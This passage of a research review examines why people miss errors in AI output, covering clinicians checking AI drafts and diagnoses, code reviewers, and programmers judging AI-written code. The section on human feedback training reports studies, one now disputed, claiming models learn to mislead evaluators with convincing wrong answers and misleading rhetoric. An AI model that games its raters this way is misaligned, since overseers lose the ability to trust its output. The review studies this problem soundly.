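The doctors' opinions have two possible explanations. The drafts may have saved the doctors effort on typing and phrasing, leaving more attention for checking, or the work may have felt easy because they did so little checking. The high miss rate favours the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first, because doctors with attention to spare may still not use it for checking.

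Records from real clinics also suggest that feeling less burdened does not reliably mean doing less work. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses to patient messages* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot by Garcia and colleagues in which clinicians reported a lower task load and less exhaustion, though they spent as much time reading and writing as before. In a trial by Tai-Seale and colleagues, doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading, took just as long to reply and sent longer replies. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes research that used 146,000 conversations from a large rural health system to compare AI drafts with real replies. The researchers concluded that doctors may spend more time correcting a draft than they would writing the reply themselves.

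Doctors in those clinics also used the drafts much less often than the doctors in the simulation, at about 20% in Garcia's pilot. Afshar and colleagues, whose work Hu and colleagues also review, found that clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts unedited or with minimal edits. A doctor who ignores a draft can't pass on its errors, so the simulation probably overstates how many bad replies reach patients. It may understate how often doctors miss an error in a draft they use, because 22% of the simulated drafts were wrong and people miss more errors when errors are rare. In another simulation that Hu and colleagues describe, about 7% of AI drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death.

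### Experience and wrong suggestions

Biro's doctors were all working in their own field, so comparing more and less experienced people requires other studies. The best-known comparison, from 2023, did not involve a language model. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into the standard categories, which run from normal to highly suspicious. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system, and 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main set were wrong. Sánchez (2026) includes the experiment in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis.

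| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was correct. Experience made a large difference only when the suggestion was wrong, and even then the very experienced radiologists chose the wrong category more than half the time.

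Part of the drop from 82.3% to 45.5% may reflect help from correct suggestions rather than harm from wrong ones. For example, if very experienced radiologists would have got 65% right without any suggestion, then a correct suggestion added about 17 points and a wrong one took away about 20. Measuring the real split would require the same radiologists' results on the same images without suggestions.

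The experimenters also simulated the AI system, choosing which suggestions would be wrong and by how much. Real software, by contrast, tends to fail more on some kinds of image than on others, and radiologists who use it for months may learn where it is weak. The radiologists in this experiment had no chance to do that. However, the simulated system was wrong 30% of the time, which gave them more reason for suspicion than most real systems would.

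*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports a study in which nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, on 20 scans, once with AI marks and once without. On scans where the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable 63.3% of the time without the marks and 23.3% of the time with them. For moderately experienced readers, the figure fell from 60.0% to 46.7%. For very experienced readers, it was 63.3% both times.

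Each of those percentages comes from only 30 readings, so a modest effect on the most experienced readers could have gone undetected. The results may also differ from those of the mammogram experiment because the advice took a different form. A mark on a scan shows the reader exactly where to look, and an expert who looks there can recognise a harmless variation in the shape of an artery. A suggested category for a whole mammogram is harder to check. This explanation would fit a point Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) make in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education: people defer more to an AI system as its output becomes harder to verify.

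Other work also finds that less experienced people agree more often with wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates on Clinical Decision-Making in Breast Imaging* (2026) compared two levels of radiology training, using written cases with AI risk estimates. The odds of automation bias at the higher level were about one-eleventh of those at the lower level (odds ratio 0.09). The study involved about 20 trainees and no real images, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

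None of these studies could assign people different levels of experience. Senior radiologists know more about scans than juniors, but they may also be more confident contradicting a computer or more practiced at overruling colleagues. If confidence is what protects them, teaching juniors more about scans might not help much. Knowing about AI doesn't seem to be enough to protect people. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice from a language model still misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

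### When the doctor would have made the same mistake

A doctor may give the same wrong diagnosis as an AI system without having followed it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found a way to estimate how often the two agree independently. They had 13 family doctors in Madrid conduct 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In about half of the consultations, chosen at random, an assistant built on the language model GPT-4o listened to the conversation and showed possible diagnoses on the screen. In the others, it produced diagnoses that the doctors didn't see.

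| | Consultations in which the AI was wrong | Doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions visible | 51 | 29 (56.9%) |
| Suggestions hidden | 47 | 19 (40.4%) |

Doctors made the suggested mistakes 57% of the time when they saw the bad advice and 40% of the time without advice, so the advice can't account for all of the mistakes that matched it. The difference of about 17 points was not statistically significant (P = 0.09), and the data are compatible with anything from a small decrease in mistakes to a 37-point increase.

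Part of the agreement probably comes from the study's design. The researchers chose cases that doctors find hard, and the assistant had only what the doctor and the patient said to work from. If the doctor never asked about a telling symptom, the assistant could miss it too. The same thing can happen whenever a reviewer supplies the information a chatbot uses. A person who doesn't realize that a fact is important may leave it out of a question, get a wrong answer, and fail to notice the error for the same reason.

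Reviewers can miss an error because they already hold the same mistaken belief, not only because they are short of attention. A doctor who believes the wrong diagnosis will find nothing suspicious in an AI answer that matches it, however carefully they read. To catch the error, they need a fact or a test result that they don't yet have.

The assistant helped overall: after statistical adjustment, the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's three choices in 74.6% of consultations with visible suggestions and 62.3% without them. The benefit appeared to be largest for the hardest cases, while in the easiest quarter of cases doctors did 7.7 points worse with the assistant. The researchers classed a case as easy if doctors had done well on it without help, and each case had only about three unaided consultations. Some cases will have looked easy because three doctors happened to get them right,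 and on those cases the assisted group was almost bound to look worse. The drop therefore may not mean that doctors abandoned diagnoses they could have made themselves. One of the study's affiliations is the company that makes the assistant, which is another reason to want the result repeated elsewhere.

### Lists, reasons and conclusions

How an answer presents its reasons may affect whether people catch its errors. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). They had 101 American radiologists each diagnose 20 real cases from a short description and one or more scans. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with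 step-by-step reasoning. The researchers neither corrected GPT-4's mistakes nor added any.

When GPT-4's main diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw a single diagnosis gave the same wrong answer 25 to 31% of the time, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong. The rate was 30% for those who saw step-by-step reasoning and 63 to 80% for those who saw a list of possible diagnoses.

People who saw lists of possible diagnoses rejected GPT-4's correct diagnoses 12 to 25% of the time, compared with 6 to 9% for people who saw step-by-step reasoning. They also did worse when GPT-4 was wrong, which suggests that they were less able to tell right diagnoses from wrong ones, not just less willing to flag errors. The amount of reading can't explain this, because the lists averaged 209 words and the step-by-step explanations 189. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five seems to cover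 every possibility, so radiologists stop thinking of others.

The comparison has a weakness because GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format. It gave four wrong diagnoses out of 20 in the step-by-step version, five in the single-diagnosis version and seven at the top of the lists. The extra errors in the lists may have been more convincing. When the researchers kept only the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant, although this also removed the cases where the format could have mattered most. Spitzer and colleagues also counted radiologists as following the advice whenever their answers matched it. If radiologists share mistakes with GPT-4 as often as the Madrid doctors did with their assistant, GPT-4 may not have influenced many of the matches that make up the 25 to 31%.

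Step-by-step reasoning did less to help people catch errors in answers to logic puzzles. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 24 professionals 15 items from a critical thinking test, each with an answer from ChatGPT, and asked whether the answer was correct. One item gives a short argument that free speech is essential to democracy, and asks whether the argument depends on the assumption that free speech hasn't always been an important part of democracy. ChatGPT answered that the assumption isn't necessary because the argument is about the present, not history.

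Eight of the 15 answers were correct. In the other seven, the researchers kept the reasoning but made the conclusion wrong, as if ChatGPT had concluded in the example above that the assumption was necessary. People could catch these errors without outside knowledge by noticing that the conclusion contradicted the reasoning.

They often didn't. Depending on the length of the answer, people judged 71 to 81% of correct answers correctly but only 25 to 54% of incorrect ones. Converting these estimates into hit and false-alarm rates shows how poorly they told the two apart:

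| Length of answer | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 24.5% | 28.5% | −0.12 | 0.63 |
| Medium | 54.2% | 18.9% | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| Long | 30.7% | 20.5% | 0.32 | 0.66 |

People flagged wrong short answers no more often than correct ones, so their judgements did not help identify errors. Telling them to be more suspicious would not have fixed this.

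Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium-length answers may be a "sweet spot". Seven wrong answers are weak evidence for this, since only two or three can have been of each length. One medium-length answer with an especially blatant contradiction could have produced much of the advantage. Longer answers also take more time to read, and the researchers measured neither reading time nor cognitive load, so the results don't show whether people struggled with long answers because they had too much to keep in mind.

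The planted errors were also unusual because a wrong conclusion followed correct reasoning. In Spitzer's experiment, whenever GPT-4 gave a wrong diagnosis, its step-by-step explanation was also wrong and led up to the mistake. The mismatch therefore gave Friedman's participants a clue that real errors may seldom provide. Some of them wrote that the reasoning seemed fine until a switch at the end, but as a group they mostly accepted the conclusion. The radiologists could compare each step of the reasoning with a scan, which may have helped more than this clue.

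### Answers that people have approved

Developers train many chatbots by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people, or a program imitating their judgements, rate highly. This could make errors harder to find even if the model makes no more of them. The model learns to avoid only the mistakes that evaluators notice, because only those lower an answer's score. After many rounds of training, the remaining mistakes may therefore mostly be ones that people overlook.

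In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about a long text, or its solutions to coding problems. After RLHF, the model convinced people more often without getting more answers right. The rate at which people accepted wrong output rose by 24.1% for the questions and 18.3% for the programs. Wen and colleagues call these acceptances "false positives" because wrong output was judged correct, but in signal detection theory they are misses when the task is to find errors.

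In a further test, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model only for correct answers. It gave more of them, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, people often found the model's explanations unconvincing and said they were unsure, because nothing in the training had encouraged it to explain itself well. People who judged answers by their explanations now doubted correct ones.

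The main result is now in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and easy for the model to exploit. When they fixed the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They acknowledge in a longer post that their evidence "is not comprehensive", and they do not question the general idea that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead.

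If they are right, we can learn little from the experiment about what ordinary RLHF does to a model, but we may still learn something about reviewers. Whatever led the model to write as it did, people with a few minutes per item accepted more of its wrong answers than they had before. Some wrong answers can therefore be much harder than others for the same reviewers to catch.

The more recent *Machine Bullshit* (2025) supports part of the original claim with a different kind of evidence. It compared a model before and after RLHF. Training increased the share of answers that received a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. It also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were technically true but misleading. This shows that people can be more satisfied with answers that deserve more suspicion. But the study measured satisfaction, and someone who is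 pleased with an answer can still notice a mistake in it when asked to look for one.

### What happened to workload?

Testing the attention account requires an experiment that varies the workload and compares familiar with unfamiliar errors. The studies of AI-written answers and advice did the following:

| Study | Familiarity | Type of error | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | All participants knew the field | Four different errors, one of each | Participants' opinions only |
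| Dratsch and colleagues | Measured as experience | Wrong categories | Not varied |
| Brain aneurysm study | Measured as experience | False marks | Not varied |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | Measured as accuracy without help | The assistant's own errors, not sorted by type | Measured as recent consultations |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Measured as experience and speciality | GPT-4's own errors, in three formats | Decision time measured, no upper limit |
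| Friedman and colleagues | Not compared | Wrong conclusions only | Length of answer varied, load not measured |
| Wen and colleagues | Not compared | Errors from a model before and after RLHF | A limit of 3 to 10 minutes |

None of these studies varied how much reviewers had to remember, or compared hurried reviewers with unhurried ones. Several measured familiarity with the subject, but none measured how much practice people had with a particular type of error, which is what mattered in the search experiments. For example, a radiologist with 20 years of experience with tumours has had very little practice with the mistakes GPT-4 makes about them.

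The Madrid study came closest to testing workload. Cusacovich and colleagues counted the consultations each doctor had completed in the previous two hours and checked whether the assistant's benefit depended on this number. The benefit appeared to be smaller for doctors who had recently done more (odds ratio 0.46), as we would expect if busy doctors were worse at telling good suggestions from bad. But busy doctors could also have gained less because they ignored good suggestions. The estimate was not significant (P = 0.08), and it concerned accuracy over all consultations, not just those where the assistant was wrong. If anything, the assistant seemed to help more towards the end of each doctor's 20 cases, which doesn't suggest growing fatigue, although this result was even less certain.

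Biro's materials could be used to test the attention account more directly. Researchers could ask half of the doctors to remember a patient's medication list while they edit. The drafts would include several errors that doctors see every week and several that they almost never see. If the memory task mainly increased misses on the rarely seen errors, that would support the attention account. If doctors with nothing else to remember still missed two-thirds of the familiar errors, the researchers would have to look for another cause, perhaps how much the doctors trusted the drafts.

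## What makes programmers miss defects in code review?

Studies of code review come closer to testing the effect of workload than studies of AI-written answers do. Researchers have measured reviewers' memory, compared small code changes with large ones, and moved the same defect from the first file to the last. All of these studies used code written by people.

### How a change reaches the reviewer

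Programmers usually review a *change*, the set of lines that a colleague wants to add, delete or replace, rather than a whole program. *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (Bosu, Greiler and Bird, 2015) describes the process at Microsoft. The programmer who wrote the change submits it to a review tool, which notifies the reviewers and highlights the lines that differ from the old version. Reviewers attach comments to particular lines, and the programmer answers them or submits an improved version. This often takes two to four rounds. When enough reviewers have approved the change, the programmer adds it to the shared code. On GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code, a change submitted for review is called a *pull request*.

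GitHub and most other review tools list files alphabetically, so an important file can come last because of its name. Bacchelli (2022) reports that reviewers start with the first file in more than half of reviews, and that almost 40% of their moves are to the next file in the list.

Reading all the code once before looking for defects may help reviewers find them. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* describes eye-tracking studies in which people who spent longer on a first read through the code then found the defect faster. Similarly, people in the proofreading experiments found more errors in a text they had already read.

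Reviewers look for defects, but they also suggest clearer names, ask how something works and learn what their colleagues are doing. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) found that developers at Microsoft reviewed code mainly to find defects, but their reviews were less about defects than expected. The number of review comments is therefore a poor measure of how many defects reviewers catch.

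### A rule in another file

For an experiment on memory and code review, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019), in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, used a small change to a text editor that lets users rearrange the columns in a list of files. In one file, the change adds a method, a named piece of code that other code can call:

`columnMoved(int from, int to)`

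The method takes a column's old position and its new one, and updates the program's record of what each column contains. In a second file, the change adds the line that calls this method when a column moves:

`columnMoved(e.getToIndex(), e.getFromIndex())`

Baum and colleagues planted a mistake in which a call passes the new position before the old one, although the method takes the old one first. Neither the call nor the method's definition looks wrong by itself, and the computer accepts the call because both positions are whole numbers.

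Suppose three columns show each file's type, status and date, and "type" moves from position 1 to position 3. The record should now read status, date, type. But the method receives the two positions in reverse order, as 3 and 1, so it moves "date" to the front. The record then reads date, type, status, which puts every column in the wrong place. If a column moves by only one place, swapping the numbers makes no difference, so a programmer who tested the feature that way would see nothing wrong.

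Programmers call such a defect *delocalized*, because finding it requires, or is much easier with, information from several parts of the code. When reviewers reach the call, they must remember that the old position comes first, or go back and check. That is easy when both lines are on the screen. In a longer change, reviewers read many such details without knowing which will matter later.

Practice at spotting bad lines would not help much here, because this call would be correct if the method took the two positions in the opposite order.

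### Memory and the size of a change

Fifty developers, 46 of them professionals, completed the experiment. They first reviewed the small change, which had 31 lines in two files and three defects, and then two larger changes in random order. Each larger change had seven files and nine or ten defects, and the reviewers saw 490 lines of one and 233 of the other. They could take as long as they liked. Afterwards, 45 of them took a memory test that required remembering letters while solving sums.

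People with better memory scores found more of the delocalized defects, but no more of the local ones. The correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.24 for delocalized defects and about zero for local ones. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.24 means that in a pair of reviewers, the one with the better memory score found more delocalized defects about 62% of the time. Finding these defects correlated more strongly with time spent reviewing (0.44) and with how often people reviewed code in their normal work (0.31).

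This is some of the most direct evidence that memory matters in code review, but the study compared different people rather than the same people under different loads. The three changes also contained only six delocalized defects. Most of the reviewers had high memory scores, and a wider range of scores might have shown a stronger link.

On average, reviewers found 59% of the defects in the small change but only 35% of those in the large ones. The small and large changes contained different defects, so Baum and colleagues also compared detection rates for one type, swapped values in a call. They had planted one such swap in the small change and two in one of the large changes. Reviewers found the swap in the small change 76% of the time, and the two in the large change 38% and 32% of the time.

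Of the 38 people who caught the swap in the small change, 20 missed one of the later swaps and 23 missed the other. They had recognised this type of defect earlier in the same session, so not knowing about it can't explain their misses. But they had found only a single example, whereas the search experiments involved thousands of trials.

Baum and colleagues could not tell whether the large changes overloaded reviewers or reviewers put less effort into them. If overload was the problem, the performance of people with poorer memories should have dropped more with the larger size, but the study found no reliable sign of this. The average review times suggest that reviewers read the large changes less carefully. They covered fewer than 4 lines a minute in the small change, compared with about 9 and 21 in the large ones.

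People always reviewed the small change first, so they were also fresher when they reviewed it. But tiredness does not seem to explain the missed swaps, because people found them about equally often in their first and second large reviews. They spent about a third less time on the second, which is also evidence against a simple link between review time and finding swaps.

The reviewers who finished may have been better than average. Of the 92 people who submitted a review of the small change, 42 did not complete the experiment. These 42 had done worse on that review and had less practice at reviewing than those who finished.

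If holding details in memory is a problem, putting related pieces of code next to each other should help. Baum and colleagues tested this by rearranging the code within the large changes. In the comparison that kept each file in one piece, 18 people found a median of 8.7 defects an hour with the better order and 5.5 with the worse one. Neither this difference nor the difference across all 50 people was statistically reliable. They had planned for at least 60 participants, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a real benefit.

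### The last file in the list

Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, tested a simpler feature of order, whether a file comes first or last. They gave 106 people, mostly software developers, a change with five short files, and planted one defect in the first file and one in the last. They swapped these two files for some participants. The participants did not know that defects had been planted.

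In one defect, the code gave no discount to customers at membership level 2, although the documentation said that levels 2 to 4 should get 10% off. The other defect was in a list of shipping rates by country. The UK entry lacked a "break", the instruction that tells the program to stop there, so the program continued to the next entry and doubled the cost.

| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
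|---|---|---|
| Wrong discount at level 2 | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The detection rate for the discount error fell from 61% to 36%, a relative drop of about 41%. Fregnan and colleagues describe this as 64% lower odds. That figure is larger because odds are the number of people who found the defect divided by the number who missed it. The smaller drop for the missing break was not statistically reliable.

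Reduced attention to the last file is a more likely explanation than memory for the effect on the discount error. The last file was on people's screens for an average of 6.1 minutes, compared with 8.6 for the first. Memory is an unlikely explanation because the documentation was only a few lines above the faulty code, and Baum and colleagues found no link between memory and local defects like this one. About three-quarters of participants said that a defect's position had not influenced whether they found it.

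Position mattered more for the discount error than for the missing break, but a rough calculation from the counts shows that this difference could easily be due to chance. If the difference is real, the attention account offers a possible explanation. When every other entry in a list ends with a break, a missing one is usually a mistake, so reviewers might learn to notice it automatically, whereas finding the discount error requires comparing the code with the documentation. However, only about half of the participants found the missing break even when it came first, so detecting it was hardly automatic.

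Fregnan and colleagues also examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 projects and found that files that appeared later in a pull request received fewer comments, even after controlling for the number of changed lines and whether the file was a test. This is a correlation, and fewer comments don't necessarily mean more missed defects.

*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined whether a file's position was linked to defects in 330,343 pull requests that each changed several files. Later bug-fixing changes involved 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of those in position 30. The difference is small, and files in different positions may differ in other ways, since alphabetical order tends to group files by folder. The measure probably also includes many bugs that the reviewed change did not introduce, since it counts more than half of all files as buggy.

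Rahman and colleagues found that files with more review comments were no less likely to be involved in later bug fixes. This may be because difficult files attract both comments and bugs, but it shows why a lack of comments can't be used to measure missed defects. Later fixes were least common in pull requests of around ten files and more common in both smaller and larger ones. Very small changes may give reviewers too little context. This finding weakens the case for making every change as small as possible, but it doesn't contradict Baum's experiment, which measured the share of planted defects that reviewers found.

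### Do people who know the code review it better?

Bosu and colleagues used about 1.5 million review comments from five Microsoft projects to study familiarity with a codebase. Seven developers rated comments they had received, and the researchers then classified another 844 themselves. They used these examples to build a program that sorted the rest into useful and not useful, mainly by checking whether the code's author had later changed the code within one line of the comment.

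When reviewers had never reviewed a file before, 32 to 37% of their comments were useful, compared with 65 to 71% when they had. The share of useful comments rose over roughly the first five reviews of a file and then levelled off at 70 to 80%. Having changed the file before made less difference. For example, it raised the share from 60 to 71% on the search engine Bing, but only from 62 to 63% on the email server Exchange.

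These figures measure how often review comments were useful, not how often reviewers found defects. Bosu and colleagues counted a comment about indentation or a misspelled name as useful because it helps keep the code tidy. They counted a newcomer's question about how the code works as not useful, even though the newcomer may have missed no defects.

The share of useful comments also leaves out the defects that nobody mentions. A reviewer who makes one good comment and misses nine defects has a perfect score. Reviewer B from the earlier example would score higher than A on this measure, because B was right about 75% of the outputs they flagged and A was right about 57%, even though A caught more of the errors.

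Familiarity probably explains part of the difference between newcomers and experienced reviewers, since someone who knows how a file works needs to ask fewer questions about it. But Bosu and colleagues did not assign reviewers to files at random. Code authors may also act more readily on comments from a reviewer they know understands the file, which would make that reviewer's comments look more useful. The finding is good evidence that reviewers who know the code give feedback that code authors act on, but only weak evidence that those reviewers miss fewer defects.

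The same study found that the share of useful comments fell as the number of files in a change rose. This agrees with Baum's finding about size but has the same limits as the other comparisons of comments.

### Knowing a defect by its usual appearance

A programmer may know a type of defect but recognise only its best-known form. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz and colleagues (2021) studied code that fails to check whether the data it receives is safe and correct. This weakness underlies more than half of the ten most dangerous software flaws on a widely used industry list.

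The best-known attack on such code is *SQL injection*. If a program builds a database command by pasting in whatever a user types, the user can enter their own command and perhaps read or delete the data. Many programmers learn to distrust code that builds commands this way. An online shop that accepts an order for minus three books has the same underlying defect, but nothing in its code resembles that pattern.

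In an online experiment, Braz and colleagues asked developers to review code with a missing check and varied whether the code also contained a visible SQL injection pattern. The pattern made the defect much easier to detect. Reviewing the code again after a prompt helped, but many developers still could not find the defect without the familiar pattern.

The result suggests that the developers had learned to recognise a particular arrangement of code rather than the general rule that a program should check its input. Kovacs and Ashby found something similar with images. But a visible pattern may also be easier to notice for reasons other than familiarity. To separate these explanations, a study would need to test people who had practised equally with both forms of the defect. Braz and colleagues also found that whether people detected the defect depended partly on how often they reviewed code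 and how much they thought about security while writing it.

### When someone has already found a bug

Reviewers can usually see one another's comments, and a comment about one bug might draw their attention to similar bugs and away from others, like the satisfaction of search seen in radiologists. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, tested this with 85 developers. Each developer reviewed one of two code changes, and each change contained two bugs of one type and one of another. Some developers saw a comment, supposedly from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two similar bugs. The researchers recorded whether the developers found the remaining two bugs.

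The comment on the first change was about a missing check for "null", a value that means there is no data. A Java program can crash if it tries to use null as real data. Reviewers often don't look for this problem when one piece of code passes a value to another, because they assume the first piece has already checked the value.

| Bug in the first change | Found after seeing the comment | Found without the comment |
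|---|---|---|
| Second missing null check | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Wrong result | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |

The comment greatly increased the number of people who found the second missing check. Java programmers know that null values cause crashes, so the comment probably didn't teach them about a new type of defect. Some who missed the bug said they had concentrated on the program's logic or didn't normally check for null. They seem to have had the knowledge they needed but not used it, like the people who knew about Noah but answered the question about Moses.

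Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments are helpful reminders and do not distract reviewers from other bugs. The evidence that comments do no harm is much weaker than the evidence that they can help. People who saw the comment found the wrong result about 16 percentage points less often. This difference was not statistically reliable, but with only 38 people, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 43 points to a gain of 11.

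In the second change, the comment pointed out a wrong result, which reviewers normally look for. The comment made no reliable difference to whether they found another wrong result or the null bug. A reminder therefore seems most useful for a defect that reviewers can recognise but would not otherwise look for. A reminder may also make them more willing to flag harmless code. Spadini and colleagues scored only the bugs that people found, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from greater sensitivity and how much from a lower criterion.

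## What changes when an AI wrote the code?

In the code review experiments, reviewers read code that another person had written and presumably understood. When a coding agent writes a change, the reviewer may be the first person to work out what it does. Agents also write much faster than people, so there is more to review, and they may make mistakes that reviewers haven't learned to expect.

### Are the bugs different?

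*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) reviews 126 studies and now covers research up to June 2026. The studies most often reported functional bugs, where the code does the wrong thing, and stability bugs, such as crashes. Gao and colleagues attribute a substantial share of these to *hallucination*, when a model invents something, such as a function that doesn't exist.

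These counts don't show whether AI systems make more mistakes than people, because that would require giving both the same tasks. For example, the survey cites work by Pearce and colleagues, who found security vulnerabilities in about 40% of the code that GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, wrote for them. Programmers might have left fewer vulnerabilities on the same tasks, or just as many. The counts also depend on what researchers look for. Researchers who only run code against tests will find wrong results and crashes, but not code that is hard to maintain.

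Gao and colleagues also describe a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers on which bugs in AI-generated code are hard to diagnose. Most respondents found most bug patterns easy to identify, especially in an editor that checks code as the programmer types. The hard ones came from misreading the request, making an unconfirmed assumption, or missing an edge case such as an empty list, all of which programmers do too.

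So the strangest AI mistakes may be among the easiest to catch. A call to a function that doesn't exist is always wrong, and the computer will usually report it. A forgotten edge case, like the missed emergencies in the doctors' drafts, is an omission, so there is no wrong text for a reviewer to notice. This is some evidence against the idea that reviewers mainly miss unfamiliar errors, since programmers have years of experience with forgotten edge cases. But the respondents could only describe bugs that someone had found, so a survey like this would miss any type of AI mistake that people usually overlook.

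### Does faulty AI code look more convincing?

In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis lists many ways a programmer can go wrong, such as a slip, an overloaded memory or a fixation on one idea. A reviewer who thinks about the problem differently can probably spot most of the resulting faults. A language model, however, writes code by repeatedly adding the most probable next piece of text, so even its faulty code tends to look correct.

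Spinellis explains why reviewers may wrongly believe they understand a change by citing research in which students overestimated how well they understood devices such as sewing machines and can openers.

The argument that AI bugs are harder to see rests on general psychology, not on data about code review. Human bugs can look plausible too. In the experiment by Baum and colleagues, the call that swapped a column's old and new positions looked correct. To support the argument, researchers would need to collect equally serious bugs from people and from models and compare how often the same reviewers miss them.

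Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) ran a narrower test in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asking 86 Python programmers to judge ten assertions each. An *assertion* is a line of code that stops the program if some condition does not hold, so programmers can use it to check a function's result. Some researchers have proposed that people review a model's assertions instead of all its code, because there is less to read. For every function, the researchers had one correct assertion and one incorrect one.

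One item used the same exercise as the ChatGPT function that returned its results unsorted. The incorrect assertion compares the result with a sorted list of the values that the two input lists share, but it builds that list without removing duplicates from the first input. For the inputs [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the correct result is [1], but the assertion expects [1, 1] and so rejects it.

The programmers judged 74% of correct assertions correctly but only 49% of incorrect ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Treating them as a single reviewer gives a hit rate of 49% and a false-alarm rate of 26%, so d' (sensitivity) is about 0.6 and c (bias toward accepting assertions) is about 0.3. More suspicion would not have helped much, because with the same d' and a neutral criterion they would have caught about 62% of the incorrect assertions but also rejected 38% of the correct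 ones.

Some assertions came with a comment explaining them in English, but the comments did not improve people's judgements overall. Inaccurate or incomplete comments led to worse judgements than accurate ones, and made people more confident than they were with no comment.

These results support one part of Spinellis's argument, that people confidently accept plausible but wrong output. They don't show that human-written assertions would have been easier to judge, because Kaufman and colleagues did not include any. The assertions also came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models, and the researchers had removed trivial assertions.

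### Errors that pass the tests

Programmers usually run code as well as read it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people who used a coding agent to write six short Python functions. Participants had at least basic Python skills but did not need professional experience. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Before handing in each function, they had to run a set of checks and get a pass.

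The agent's code was correct on two of the six tasks. On two others, it had a defect that made the checks fail, and on the remaining two it had a *silent defect*, which the checks did not detect. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

In one task, the function had to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing with a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose the error. But a test with a charge of 20 and a refund of 20 would show a balance of 20 instead of zero.

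Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got in each task:

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
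| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced evidence of the defect. Most of these participants had done some extra checking, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to review its own work, but they had not worked out what could be wrong with this function. Counting test runs would therefore overstate how well programmers check, just as counting edited drafts would overstate how well doctors do.

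Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Fixing a defect also takes time, so the difference doesn't prove that longer checking leads to more detection. When participants succeeded, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. General measures of gaze, recorded with smart glasses, did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

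### Experience, confidence and a recent failure

Skill in Python seemed to help. Self-rated beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact percentages could easily differ in another group. Experience with AI agents, unlike skill in Python, showed no link to success.

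Participants were also poor at recognising when they had missed something. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the failures for which they gave a rating. Less experienced people were not correspondingly less confident, which fits Spinellis's worry that junior programmers are more likely to accept faulty code because they can't tell how little they understand.

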